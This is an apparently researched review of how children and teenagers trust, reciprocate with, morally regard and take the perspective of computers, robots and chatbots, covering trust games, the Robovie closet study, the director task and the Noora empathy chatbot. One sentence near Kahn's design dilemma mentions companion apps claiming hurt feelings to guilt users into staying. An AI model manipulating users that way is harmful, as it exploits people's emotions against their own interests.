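Like many others, the Beijing and Dutch experiments used stand-ins for real partners. Berman, Plante and Roy (2024), in *It takes two*, note that in most trust-game studies with adolescents the partner was a computer, sometimes without the participants' knowledge. In *Self-reported childhood family adversity is linked to an attenuated gain of trust*, the 570 participants entrusted their coins to an algorithm presented as a person. *Trust and mindreading in adolescents* describes a screen that announced a connection to another school and then showed the first letter of the other player's name. The other player was invented, because real-time games between schools were practically impossible to arrange.

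Researchers have good reasons for presenting a program as a person, because a program can treat every participant alike. But the experiment then shows how teenagers treat something that behaves in a certain way and that they believe to be a person. If the result depends largely on that belief, it will not carry over to a chatbot, which may behave in the same way but which the user knows to be software. *Social Cognition and Friendships in Adolescents With Autistic-Like Experiences and Psychotic-Like Experiences* avoided this deception, and its participants knew that they were playing with an avatar and not with a human partner. Its results and those of the deceptive studies are all called measures of trust, though the participants had quite different ideas of whom they were trusting.

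Berman and colleagues paired 248 pupils, with an average age of 15.1, with anonymous classmates for ten rounds of the trust game. They carried the game sheets between players by hand, and nobody could identify their partner afterwards. Trust grew during the first half of the game and fell as the last round approached, when each partner had less to gain from staying honest. A program on a fixed schedule does not respond to this change in incentives, so a teenager playing against it cannot learn to anticipate how a real partner might.

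Believing that a partner is human can by itself change how students converse. In *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003), Shechtman and Horowitz had 130 undergraduates discuss by text which items would help them survive in a desert. All received replies from the same script, but half believed the replies came from another student in the next room, and half believed they came from a computer. Those who believed they were talking to a student wrote longer comments, averaging 35 words against 28. They also made an average of 11.9 remarks that had to do with the relationship, such as compliments, questions to the partner, personal disclosures and hostile comments, compared with 2.8 in the other group. Both groups thought their partner equally expert.

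Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, used one recorded voice for a mock job interview and told 40 students that it belonged either to a person or to an artificially intelligent program. The students smiled more and filled more silences for the "person", but there was no detectable difference in their opinions of the interviewer. With so few students, the study could have missed a real difference in opinion. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on questionnaires, since people may describe a machine and a person in similar terms but behave differently towards them.

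### The claim that people treat computers socially anyway

Influential research by Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford predicts that the label should matter much less. From the 1990s, they argued that computers are social actors, and that people treat a machine politely or return its favours out of automatic social habit, without needing to believe it has feelings. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) concluded that people "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers".

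Reciprocity was one of those rules. In *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 76 people search for information on a computer, which gave them either very useful or mediocre results. The participants could then help a computer by comparing colours on the screen, supposedly so that it could build a palette suited to human eyes. Half did this on the same machine and half on an identical one. After receiving useful information, people completed more comparisons on the machine that had provided it than on the other machine (11.0 against 5.9) and made fewer mistakes. After receiving mediocre information, they made more mistakes on the machine that had provided it, which Fogg and Nass interpreted as retaliation.

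Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, extended the idea to confiding. Reciprocity and the sequence of the exchange both affected how likely people were to reveal intimate things about themselves through a computer. A second experiment suggested that exchanging intimate information could also affect how people behaved in later interactions. Confiding is closer to friendship than colour matching is, since Sullivan thought chums came to feel valued by confiding in each other.

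There are two reasons to be careful with the colour experiment. First, the reported test statistic for the number of comparisons, t = 14.6 with 38 people, implies that the two groups differed by nearly five standard deviations. Effects that large are extremely rare in psychology, so the figure may be a reporting error. Second, the experiment had no human partner for comparison. It can show that people treat a helpful machine better than an identical, unfamiliar one, but not that they treat it as well as they would treat a helpful person. Aharoni and Fridlund point out that many similar experiments also lacked a human comparison, and that those with one usually found weaker social behaviour towards machines. The two bodies of evidence are therefore compatible, because people can reciprocate with a computer and still reciprocate more with each other.

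Later attempts to repeat the original findings have had little success. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) closely followed a 1994 experiment in which people rated a computer tutor more politely when the tutor itself, rather than a different computer, asked for their opinion. In the original, ratings averaged 5.6 out of 10 on the same computer and 4.5 on a different one, with only ten people in each group. Heyselaar tested 132 people, mostly students in their early twenties, and both averages were 5.7.

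This experiment was about politeness, and Heyselaar notes that other social rules need their own replications. Participants familiar with cloud services may also have assumed that the two computers shared data, and so been polite to both. Heyselaar prefers the explanation that people respond socially to technology while it is new. Studies with newer devices, including one on reciprocity towards the voice assistant Alexa, did find social responses. If this explanation is right, teenagers who have grown up with chatbots may treat them less socially than their parents do. However, chatbots also talk far more like people than a 1994 desktop did, and a desktop experiment cannot show which influence is stronger.

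*I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop* (Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues, 2012) came closer to testing reciprocity itself. It repeated parts of Fogg's experiment and found that students did no more favours for a helpful computer than for an unhelpful one. But the experiment did not include a second, identical computer, and the 54 students analysed varied so much in how many favours they did that it could reliably have detected only a difference of about nine or more. Fogg and Nass had found a difference of about five. So reciprocity towards plain computers has not been disproved, but the evidence for it is weaker than one would expect for such a well-known finding.

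### Adults who know that an AI is playing

More recent experiments use current AI, though mostly with adults. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had 2,905 people with an average age of about 40 play five economic games in which ChatGPT sometimes made the other player's decision. In the trust game, 74% of participants trusted a human and 62% trusted ChatGPT. In the prisoner's dilemma, 56% cooperated with a human and 49% with ChatGPT. When participants did not know whether a human or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved much as they did with a human.

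ChatGPT played on behalf of a real person, who received the money, so participants who held back left another person with less, as they would have in an ordinary game. Cooperation seems to have dropped because participants expected ChatGPT to be less kind. Dvorak and colleagues found no significant change in their index of reciprocity. Participants also said they cared less about equality when an AI made the decision.

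Petrova (2026) notes in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* that these were single encounters between strangers, mostly recruited through British online platforms, and that people might adapt to an AI they met repeatedly. Tan, Li and Wu (2025) tested repeated encounters in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* and found something close to the opposite of the single-encounter result. Their 148 participants played 20 rounds with each of six partners, some labelled human and some AI. Every partner returned money at a preset rate of 25%, 50% or 75%. Participants invested equally in both kinds at the start, but over time they invested more in the partners labelled AI and were less likely to stop investing in them after a loss.

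This is the opposite of what Liu and colleagues' study found, where participants resumed cooperation more readily with a supposed peer. One possible reason is that people take it personally when a human partner fails to repay them, but see a program's failure to repay as bad luck. The children in the laboratory, by contrast, had met their peer and had some reason to repair the relationship.

The extra trust in AI also showed little reciprocity. Tan and colleagues found that investment in human partners fell faster the less those partners returned, while AI partners' return rates made no significant difference to how investment in them changed over time.

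### One expectation for everyone, or two

None of this shows how dealing with a machine affects a teenager's dealings with people. The learning rule from the trust and cooperation games helps make that question precise. Suppose a teenager starts out expecting a favour to be returned with probability 0.5, and has a learning rate of 0.2. Each returned favour closes a fifth of the remaining gap between that expectation and 1. After ten returned favours, the gap has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.05, so the expectation is about 0.95.

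If all ten favours came from a chatbot, a teenager who keeps a single expectation for everybody will also expect 0.95 from a new classmate the next morning, while one who keeps separate expectations for machines and people will still expect 0.5. In an intermediate case, where each exchange with the chatbot changed the expectation about people a quarter as much (a learning rate of 0.05), the teenager would expect about 0.70.

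| How the teenager learns | Expectation of the chatbot | Expectation of a new classmate |
|---|---|---|
| One expectation for everyone | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Partly shared | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Separate expectations | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The consequences of pooling depend on how often the teenager deals with each kind of partner. Suppose that classmates return half the favours they receive. After ten exchanges with classmates alone, the inflated expectation would fall back to about 0.55 on average, so a brief spell with a very obliging chatbot would do little lasting harm. But if nine in ten exchanges continued to be with the chatbot, the expectation would stay around 0.95, and people would keep disappointing the teenager.

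Pooling could also help a teenager whom classmates have treated badly. A teenager who expects only 0.2 from them would expect about 0.91 after the same ten favours and might risk asking someone for help. Whether that is good for the teenager depends on whom they ask. The rule also describes only expectations. A teenager could accurately predict how people behave and still get little practice in cooperating again after a quarrel.

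On balance, the data suggest that people keep their expectations of humans and machines at least partly separate. In the Dutch experiment with colour-coded strangers, players as young as eight learned different expectations for two groups. Participants in Liu and colleagues' study behaved differently depending on the label. Adults in Dvorak and colleagues' study expected less kindness from ChatGPT before it had done anything, and Tan and colleagues' participants learned less from an AI's failures than from a person's. Separation may also increase with use. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a recent proposal that people who often deal with machines develop "human-media" scripts for them, instead of using the habits they have with each other.

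Teenagers may distinguish between partners less sharply than adults do. In *How Adolescents and Adults Learn About Changes in the Trustworthiness of Others*, where partners changed their behaviour midway, adolescents distinguished less than adults did between the partner who began well and the one who began badly. This finding may not apply to a chatbot and a classmate, which are much easier to tell apart than two players in a trust game.

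None of these experiments settles the question, because a teenager might expect more of a chatbot than of classmates and still come to expect a little more of classmates because of the chatbot. Researchers would need to measure what *Trusting Wisely?* calls a decision prior, which is what a player expects of a partner before learning anything about them. They could randomly assign teenagers to play many rounds with one of two programs, one that returns nearly every favour and one that returns only half, and tell them that their partner is a program. Each teenager would then play with a real, unfamiliar classmate. If those who had played with the more generous program trusted the classmate more in the first round, some of what they had learned from the program would have carried over.

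## What children and teenagers think they owe a robot

A teenager who keeps sharing coins with a program may be doing so because it is a good strategy, so games alone cannot show whether young people think they owe a machine anything. Believing that a machine has feelings, feeling obliged to treat it in a certain way, and giving something up for its sake are three different things. They usually go together among friends, but they do not have to. For example, a girl can be sure that a neighbour's cat has feelings without thinking that she owes it food, and a boy who feels no duty to a charity may still put a coin in its collection tin because his teacher is watching.

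### Robovie and the closet

*Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) reports the most detailed interviews that include teenagers. Ninety children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15, spent 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie at the University of Washington. Robovie greeted them by name, talked about a coral aquarium, asked them to move a ball out of its way and played a guessing game. It also asked for a hug, and 94% of the children gave it one.

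During the next round of the game, while Robovie was guessing, a second experimenter came in and said that the robot had to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. The researchers had Robovie reply that this was unfair because it had not had enough chances to guess. When the experimenter answered that it was just a robot, Robovie said that the remark hurt its feelings. Finally, it said it was scared of the dark and of being alone. The researchers then interviewed the child for 50 minutes.

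The researchers operated Robovie remotely, partly because no robot of the time could have held the conversation by itself and partly to give every child nearly the same session. This reversed the setup of many trust games, in which participants take a program for a person. Most of the children did not suspect that a person was in control. Towards the end, the interviewer mentioned another child who thought that somebody at a nearby computer was controlling Robovie, and 81% of the participants disagreed with that child.

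The table gives the percentage of each age group who agreed with a statement about Robovie.

| Statement | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is intelligent | 93 | 73 | 70 | 79 |
| It has feelings | 67 | 70 | 43 | 60 |
| It can be my friend | 83 | 87 | 60 | 77 |
| I could trust it with a secret | 60 | 60 | 50 | 57 |
| If it said it was sad, I would feel a need to comfort it | 83 | 93 | 67 | 81 |
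| Stopping its turn was unfair to it | 90 | 100 | 73 | 88 |
| Putting it in the closet was wrong | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
| It should get paid if it teaches all day | 50 | 50 | 24 | 42 |
| It should have a vote in US presidential elections | 53 | 27 | 20 | 33 |
| People should not be able to sell it | 17 | 12 | 3 | 11 |

For comparison, 98% said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet in a similar situation, and none objected to putting a broom there. The children placed Robovie between the two, and 38% would not say whether it was alive. One called it "half living, half not".

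Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter test of moral judgement. A child had to say that putting Robovie in the closet was wrong, that it would be wrong even in a country where people did it all the time, and give a reason based on fairness or harm to Robovie. Only 31% of the children met all three conditions, compared with 74% when the interviewer asked about a person.

One objection is that the children were playing along, much as an audience gets caught up in a play without mistaking the actor for King Lear. Kahn and colleagues answer that the children held to their views throughout a long interview, even though the interviewer sometimes challenged them. They also cite an experiment by Rachel Severson, a member of their team, who asked children aged 7 and 10 directly whether they had to pretend that a robot dinosaur could feel. Children admitted to pretending about a stuffed dog but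 not about the dinosaur.

This is a fair answer to the charge of pretence, but some of the children may simply have believed Robovie, which had just told them that its feelings were hurt. The experiment had no comparison robot that went into the closet without complaining, so it cannot show how much of the children's concern came from the robot's own claims.

### What changes by fifteen

The averages for all 90 children overstate how much teenagers grant Robovie, because two-thirds of the participants were 9 or 12. The 15-year-olds granted it the least on every question in the table. They answered an average of 5.6 of the 14 moral questions in its favour, compared with 8.6 for the two younger groups combined. The 9- and 12-year-olds did not differ significantly from each other on any of the three scales, which covered Robovie's mental life, social qualities and moral standing.

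The older participants were as likely as the younger ones to believe, mistakenly, that Robovie acted by itself. Many apparently believed this and still doubted that the robot could be hurt.

The 15-year-olds also disagreed with one another more than the younger children did. When Kahn and colleagues grouped the participants by their pattern of answers, 14 of the 30 teenagers were in the group with moderate to low scores on everything, compared with 11 of the 60 younger children. The researchers conclude that more than half of the 15-year-olds saw Robovie as a mental, social and partly moral being. That is a generous reading, because although most said it could be a friend, fewer than half said it had feelings, and only 12 of the 30 were in the two groups that scored high on both mental and social qualities. The percentages are also rough because there were so few participants of each age.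 In the study, 43% of the 15-year-olds said that Robovie had feelings, but the share among similar teenagers could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to three-fifths.

Kahn and colleagues had no adult group, and they allow that adolescents might be the most sceptical age group, with belief recovering later. Newer experiments strengthen the case for a lasting decline. In *Developmental changes in the perceived moral standing of robots*, Reinecke, Wilks and Bloom (2025) told 116 children aged 4 to 13 and 156 adults the same short stories, in which a boy pushes someone called Drew to the ground or calls him a mean name. Drew was another boy, a robot or a toy bear, depending on the participant. Participants then rated, from 0 to 3, how much Drew could think and feel and how badly the incident hurt him.

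| Average rating | Children: boy | Children: robot | Adults: boy | Adults: robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can remember, plan, communicate and control himself | 2.26 | 2.19 | 2.49 | 1.79 |
| Can feel fear, anger, hunger and happiness | 2.50 | 1.75 | 2.63 | 0.34 |
| The incident hurt him | 2.78 | 2.40 | 2.27 | 0.76 |

Adults still credited the robot with a fair amount of thinking but almost no feeling, and thought it suffered about as little as the toy bear. In a further experiment with 148 children aged 5 to 10, the older children were already more willing to say that mistreating a robot was okay. Ideas about fair shares change in the same direction. In *When it is ok to give the Robot Less* (2023), 273 children aged 4 to 9 judged an unequal split fairer when a robot got the smaller share than when another child did, and in the second of its two experiments this difference grew with age.

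These studies can't be combined into a single age trend, because the adults judged a cartoon robot they had never met, while the 15-year-olds had just hugged a real one and watched it go into a closet. Still, Reinecke and colleagues found that adults did not rate robots as highly as the nine-year-olds did. If they had, the teenagers' doubts would look like a passing phase.

### Concern that costs nothing

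In the interviews about Robovie, children who believed the robot had feelings did not always grant it moral claims, and the reverse was also true. One group of 28 children credited it with many mental and social qualities but answered only about half of the moral questions in its favour. Another eight averaged 10.3 out of 14 on the moral questions but only 1.6 out of 4 on mental states. These eight may have cared about something other than the robot's feelings, since a person can object to crushing a robot because it is wasteful, just as they might object to smashing a good computer.

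Adults who live with a machine can show a similar gap. Kahn and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of more than 3,000 postings in online forums about AIBO, a robot dog. Mental states came up in 60% of the results and companionship or other social qualities in 59%, but only 12% of postings treated AIBO as having moral standing. The 12% is probably too low, because nobody had asked the members about morality. Still, some members were clearly fond of AIBO without saying they owed it anything.

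The questions about Robovie also differed in how much money a favourable answer would cost people. Support was 88% for giving it another turn, which would cost nothing, 42% for paying it, which would cost an employer money, and 11% for banning its sale, which would cost its owner more. When the interviewer described an Earth without humans, where visiting aliens wanted to sell the robots, 63% of the children objected. They may have been more generous because no human interests were at stake. Or they may have known that people buy and sell robots, and had no such custom in mind for aliens.

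At the closet door, the children had a chance to do something for Robovie, but very few said anything. The researchers counted 1% of children as making a minimal remark and 3% as making a longer one, although they counted remarks that went beyond the scripted conversation separately. One child told Robovie that it could still guess the answer in the time it had left. The children's silence is hard to interpret because contradicting an unfamiliar adult takes courage, and no child watched the experimenter shut a person in the closet, so nobody knows whether they would have spoken up for a human.

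Reinecke and colleagues measured more directly what children would give up. They gave 151 children aged 5 to 10 four tokens at a time, which the children could keep and exchange for a prize or give to a boy, a robot, a toy bear or a rock. This is the dictator game, in which the recipient has no say and cannot give anything back. The children gave significantly less to the rock than to the boy or the robot, and their gifts to the boy and the robot did not differ significantly. Older children favoured the boy over the robot somewhat more, though this age effect was only just statistically significant. Children who attributed more thoughts and feelings to a recipient also tended to give it more.

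So belief and sacrifice are at least weakly connected. But some children gave tokens to the rock, almost certainly not out of concern for its feelings. They made every choice in front of an experimenter, which Reinecke and colleagues acknowledge may have made them more generous, and a child who wants to look kind will give to whatever is on the screen. The oldest children in the experiment were also only 10, much younger than the 15-year-olds who showed the drop after meeting Robovie.

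### Returning a robot's offers

The dictator game leaves out reciprocity, because the recipient never gets a turn. Leisten, Heyselaar and colleagues (2025), in *Children's Reciprocity and Relationship Formation With a Robot Across Age*, had 147 children aged 5 to 12 play an ultimatum game in which the two players took turns making the offer. If a robot offers a child two coins out of ten, the child can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing, or accept it and offer only two coins on the next turn. If the robot offers five, the child can offer five in return.

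Each child played with a robot and with another child, and reciprocated similarly with both. Children aged 8 to 10 reciprocated less than younger and older children, which does not fit Piaget's timetable very well. He thought that children of about that age cared most about equality and considered it fair to hit back. The dip appeared with both partners, which suggests that the children brought the same habits to both games.

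Treating the two partners alike does not show that the children felt they owed the robot anything. When players take turns, they may make a generous offer to get one back, whoever the partner is, so children who wanted only coins might have behaved the same way. In *Reciprocity in Human-Robot Interaction*, Sandoval, Brandstetter and colleagues found that participants in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a short ultimatum game cooperated more with humans than with a robot, but tended to reciprocate equally with both. A player can start out less generous towards a machine and still respond to its moves in the usual way.

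Children also consider how a robot has treated someone else. This is indirect reciprocity, in which a person who helps one individual gains a reputation and receives help from others. Neto, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions*, had children aged 8 to 10 watch a robot play a game with another child before playing with it themselves. Each player had three LEGO bricks and could risk them or keep them. If both took the risk, each finished with five. If only one did, that player lost all three and the other kept theirs. Among the 116 children in the analysis, 81% took the risk after seeing the robot cooperate, and 36% did so after seeing it refuse.

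A robot can therefore acquire a reputation among children, at least for a few minutes. But the result again doesn't show that children feel they owe the robot anything. If *p* is the chance that the robot will cooperate, taking the risk earns 5*p* bricks on average and holding back earns 3. A child who cares only about bricks should take the risk whenever *p* is above 0.6. A child who has just seen the robot cooperate has good reason to expect it to do so again, and could take the risk without feeling grateful on the other child's behalf. A researcher outside the room was also operating this robot, and the children all came from one school.

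### From a robot in the room to a chatbot on a phone

None of these experiments tested teenagers with a chatbot. The interviews about Robovie included teenagers, but Robovie had arms and a head and stood in the same room. *Communicative and social consequences of interactions with voice assistants* (Aeschlimann, Bleiker and colleagues, 2020) came closer to a chatbot, but with much younger children. In this study, 72 children aged 5 and 6 searched for treasure with either a person or a voice assistant. The partner described either what it knew about the objects or its experience with them, and the children later did a sharing task and a helping task.

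The children enjoyed the hunt with both partners, but they gave the voice assistant less information. What they told a human was related to the kind of information the human had given them, but they didn't adjust to the voice assistant in this way. The kind of information also influenced their sharing more when it came from a human. With a voice assistant, then, some children seem even at five to do less of the mutual adjusting that Piaget and Youniss thought so important. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, children treated a robot and a child alike. The robot's body could explain the difference, but so could the tasks. An offer of coins needs an answer whoever makes it, but to work out what a partner needs to know, a child has to be interested in what the partner is thinking.

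Children can probably believe that a machine has a mind even if it has no body. Jayathilake and Ma (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, reviewed 35 studies of people under 18 and concluded that coherent conversation alone can lead children to attribute human qualities to a chatbot. They also describe a "dual consciousness", in which children hold conflicting ideas about what the chatbot is, much like those who called Robovie neither alive nor lifeless. A body may still give children an occasion for concern, because shutting a protesting robot in a dark closet looks like harm, whereas a teenager who closes an app sees nothing happen to the chatbot.

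Teenagers who use AI companions also seem to distinguish thinking from feeling. For *Do AI Companions Understand?*, McStay and Bakir (2026) surveyed 1,009 British users aged 13 to 18 in November 2025 and found that most believed AI companions can think or understand. Most did not believe the systems can feel, according to Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026). The adults in the stories about Drew made much the same distinction about a robot.

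That distinction matters because judgements of harm depend more on whether something can feel than on whether it can think. Reinecke and colleagues asked children aged 5 to 10 whether mistreating Drew was okay, and the children's belief that he could feel predicted their answers more strongly than their belief that he could think. If the same is true of teenagers, many will consider a chatbot clever enough to confide in but feel they owe it nothing in return. However, the survey covered only companion users, and teenagers who avoid companions may attribute even less to them.

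The decline with age is the finding most likely to carry over to teenagers and chatbots, since it appears with both a live robot and pictures, and in judgements of feelings, fairness and harm. The percentages are much less likely to carry over, because Robovie's 60% for friendship at age 15 was measured after one carefully staged meeting, while a teenager may talk to the same chatbot every night for a year. Longer contact could strengthen the attachment or give the teenager more chances to notice that the software never needs anything.

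Kahn and colleagues see a dilemma for designers. A robot that does whatever a child demands removes "the essential tug and tussle of peer interaction", and might get the child used to giving orders. They also worry that children who mistreat robots could come to mistreat people, although the evidence they cite concerns violent television and video games. A robot that objects and says it is hurt restores some of that tussle, but only by claiming feelings it does not have. A companion app can use the same claims to make its user feel guilty for leaving.

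A chatbot could push back without claiming to be hurt. If a teenager asks for help with a message to a friend, it can point out that a sentence sounds cruel, or decline to make the message nastier. The teenager might then learn how the message would come across. But the chatbot would have no injury to forgive, so any apology would still have to go to the friend.

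## Perspective-taking: the director task and chatbots for practising conversation

To notice that a message sounds cruel, a teenager has to imagine how her friend will read it. According to Selman's levels, most children can coordinate two points of view by about 12, at least when an interviewer asks them to. Doing this unprompted while occupied with something else is harder, and researchers often study it with the director task.

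### Shelves, a director and a rule

Dumontheil, Apperly and Blakemore (2010), in *Online usage of theory of mind continues to develop in late adolescence*, gave a computer version of the task to 177 girls and women aged 7 to 27. Psychologists use "theory of mind" for much the same ability as perspective-taking. Each participant saw a picture of shelves with 16 slots and eight objects. A man called the director stood behind the shelves. Five slots had a back panel that hid their contents from the director but not from the participant. A recorded voice, supposedly his, told the participant which object to move.

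In one example, the shelves hold three balls, and a back panel hides the smallest, a golf ball, from the director. When he asks for the small ball, he must mean the tennis ball, which is the smaller of the two he can see. A participant who forgets the director's point of view will move the golf ball. Eight instructions involved a conflict of this kind. In eight others, an irrelevant object such as a toy plane replaced the golf ball, so the tennis ball was the small ball from both points of view.

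The second half of the experiment had no director. Participants heard similar instructions and followed a rule to ignore anything in a slot with a grey background. Both halves required them to keep something in mind and resist the tempting object, but only the first required them to consider what somebody else could see. A girl who makes mistakes because of a poor memory or weak self-control should therefore make them in both halves.

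Participants made more errors with the director than with the rule. Between the ages of 7 and 17, accuracy improved at about the same pace in both halves of the task. The 14- to 17-year-olds matched the adults when following the rule, but made more errors than the adults with the director. Dumontheil and colleagues conclude that the memory and self-control the task requires are mature by the mid-teens, but that people keep getting better at using another person's viewpoint. Before the task began, all participants had correctly named an object the director could not see, so the older teenagers knew that his view differed from theirs, even though they did not always act on it.

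The statistics behind this conclusion are not very strong. The age gap differed between the two halves (p = 0.03), but the direct comparison of 35 older teenagers with 36 adults in the director half just missed significance (p = 0.052). Everyone did the director half first, so that nobody could use the rule as a shortcut. Practice may therefore have made the rule half look easier than it was, although this would explain the change in the age gap only if teenagers gained more from practice than adults.

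A minority of participants may also account for much of the gap. Dumontheil and colleagues had to exclude anyone who had no correct answers in one of the conditions from their analysis of response times. This removed nine of the 35 older teenagers and five of the 36 adults.

A larger experiment in Oslo makes the finding more convincing. Tamnes, Overbye and colleagues (2018), in *Social Perspective Taking Is Associated With Self-Reported Prosocial Behavior*, tested 293 people aged 7 to 26 with simpler instructions and excluded the few who got every trial of any one type wrong. Across all ages, participants fell for the trap in 13.2% of trials with the director and 4.4% with the rule. Adolescents again did worse than adults with the director (p = 0.007) but not with the rule.

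These percentages depend heavily on the version of the task. *The influence of prosocial priming on visual perspective taking and automatic imitation* briefly reviews published studies, in which adults' accuracy ranged from 54% to 88%. Teenagers of similar ages also differ widely. *Social cognition during adolescence* (Dumontheil, 2019) describes an experiment in which researchers divided 50 people aged 13 to 18 into weaker and stronger perspective-takers. The weaker group made errors in 70.8% of trials and the stronger group in 8.0%. Because the researchers grouped participants by score, some gap was inevitable, but this one is far larger than the average difference between teenagers and adults.

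### Inclination or ability

Adults make these mistakes too, even when it is very obvious that the other person doesn't know something. *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric* describes an experiment in which the listeners themselves hid an object in an opaque bag. Hiding it made them no better at remembering that the director did not know about it.

Dumontheil and colleagues suspect that after the mid-teens people consider the speaker's view more readily, but are no better at doing so. When their participants answered correctly, they were faster with the director than with the rule, which suggests that taking his view was not especially laborious. The Oslo teenagers and adults were slower with the director, however, so the timing evidence is mixed. Eye movements offer better support. In *Development of online use of theory of mind during adolescence*, Symeonidou, Dumontheil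 and colleagues (2016) tracked the gaze of 65 people aged 9 to 29. According to Tamnes and colleagues' summary, the age groups did not differ significantly in how they processed the director's perspective, which would mean that older people take it more often but in much the same way.

If the inclination to take another person's perspective is what develops in adolescence, then it matters how much reason a conversation partner gives a teenager to do so. A friend who takes offence when she doesn't gives her a strong reason.

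### Cameras, grey slots and real directors

A more basic objection is that participants can do well on the task without thinking about anybody's mind. Santiesteban, Shah and colleagues (2014), in *Mentalizing or submentalizing in a communication task*, replaced the director with a camera, and participants had to work out which objects would appear in the photograph. The 38 adults, 20 of them autistic, scored 79% with the director and 80% with the camera. The autistic adults did as well as the others, although most of them had taken a separate test of understanding other minds, on which they did poorly as a group.

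Santiesteban and colleagues infer that people work out what is in front of the director, which is a spatial problem, and need not think about what he sees. On this account, the London participants found the rule easier because it did not require them to work out lines of sight. Part of what improves in late adolescence could then be a spatial skill.

Rubio-Fernández (2016), in *The director task*, argues that a participant can also succeed through selective attention, by ignoring the hidden slots. She tested this with 21 pairs of students. In each pair, one student directed and the other followed. The follower saw four pictures and believed that the director could not see the one on a grey background. In the second half of the game, Rubio-Fernández secretly let the director see it. A director who now saw two fish would ask for "the orange fish", when, as far as the follower knew, "the fish"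 should have been enough.

Sixteen of the 21 followers became suspicious because the director used words that only made sense if she could see the grey cell. Four others noticed nothing odd and said they had tried to ignore that cell. All 21 clicked on the right picture every time, so a person can get a perfect score whether they follow the director's thoughts closely or pay them no attention.

The experiment also shows that people keep track of what a real partner knows. Rubio-Fernández therefore objects to cartoon directors, which have no thoughts to consider unless the participant pretends that they do. She compares testing people with them to assessing a tennis player who is playing against a wall.

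One of two replies comes from Legg, Olivier and colleagues (2017). In *Error rate on the director's task*, they gave adults one of three versions of the task. The error rate was 16.7% when opaque barriers hid objects from the director, 10.0% when red see-through barriers changed the colours he saw, so that a yellow ball looked orange to him, and 3.9% when there was only a rule and no director. If people simply ignored certain slots, they should have found the task about equally easy with and without a director. However, the result does not answer the camera experiment, because the rule version removed the line of sight as well as the director.

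The other reply is that scores on the task are related to how people treat each other. In Oslo, participants aged 12 to 26 who did better specifically with the director described themselves as more helpful and considerate, though this accounted for only about 2% of the variation. The 50 teenagers in the experiment Dumontheil describes also played trust games. The stronger perspective-takers trusted more, but reduced their trust more sharply when the other player was unfair. Seeing someone else's point of view evidently makes teenagers more discriminating as well as nicer. General mental ability could still explain both results.

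Results from a different kind of test agree with those from the director task. *Assessing metarepresentational abilities in adolescence* reports that, among people aged 14, 17 and 20, the older participants were better at problems about what one person thinks a second person thinks a third believes. It seems fairly safe to say that young people keep getting better at handling other people's viewpoints until about 20. It is uncertain how much of the improvement on the director task comes from attention or spatial skill.

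### What a teenager has to work out about a chatbot

With a chatbot, the teenager is in the director's position, because she gives the instructions and the software lacks some of the information she has. If she types "Sam is being weird again, what should I do?", a chatbot with no record of earlier conversations has no information about Sam. To get useful advice, she has to notice this and explain the situation, which gives her practice in working out what a partner knows.

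But she can easily skip it. The chatbot will usually reply with an answer or a question anyway, and if the answer is poor, she only has to send one more message. A friend who can't follow the story may get bored or feel left out. The five- and six-year-olds in the treasure hunt told a voice assistant less than they told a person, but we don't yet know whether teenagers do the same with a chatbot.

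Wants and resentments are a different matter. Suppose a girl gets into the basketball team and her best friend does not. Before she says anything, she has to guess whether her friend already knows, how much she minded, and whether she would rather hear it now or be left alone for a day. The girl can tell a chatbot at once, without holding back her excitement, because it did not want a place on the team. There is nothing wrong with enjoying that, but it gives her no practice in tact.

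The students who grew suspicious about the orange fish assumed that people add words for a reason. A teenager makes a similar assumption when a friend replies "fine" instead of "yeah, fine!" and she wonders what is wrong. An oddly worded reply from a chatbot may reveal nothing except how the software produces text, so there is less to learn from looking for a reason behind it.

In *The Developing Social Brain*, Blakemore (2010) asked whether robot companions are the same as real friends. She describes an experiment in which nine-month-old American babies heard Mandarin from a speaker who played with them, from a video of the speaker or from a sound recording. Only the babies with the live speaker learned to tell certain Mandarin sounds apart. The experiment is a reason to test whether social learning from a machine carries over to people, but it does not predict the answer, because a chatbot,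 unlike a video, responds to its user, and learning sounds is very different from learning tact.

### Noora and empathetic replies

Some developers have built chatbots that do require the user to think about feelings. Noora, from Stanford University, is for autistic people who want help responding when someone tells them about an emotional experience. Koegel, Ponder and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial, published as *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*. Dolan (2026) describes the trial in detail in *Stanford scientists’ AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show*.

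In each exercise, Noora presents a statement, such as a complaint about a stressful job. The user decides whether it is positive, negative or neutral, then speaks or types a reply. Confetti appears if the reply is supportive, and Noora suggests a better one if it is off-topic or unsupportive. People wrote and checked the opening statements in advance so that the language model could not invent an inappropriate one, but the model responds freely to the user's replies. According to Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism*, the team prepared the model by simulating users with varying levels of empathy.

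The trial had 30 participants aged 11 to 35, all of whom could hold a conversation for 20 minutes but had some difficulty with empathetic replies. Half used Noora for about four weeks, and the other half went on a waiting list. The researchers asked the Noora group to do ten exercises a day, five days a week, or about 200 replies in total.

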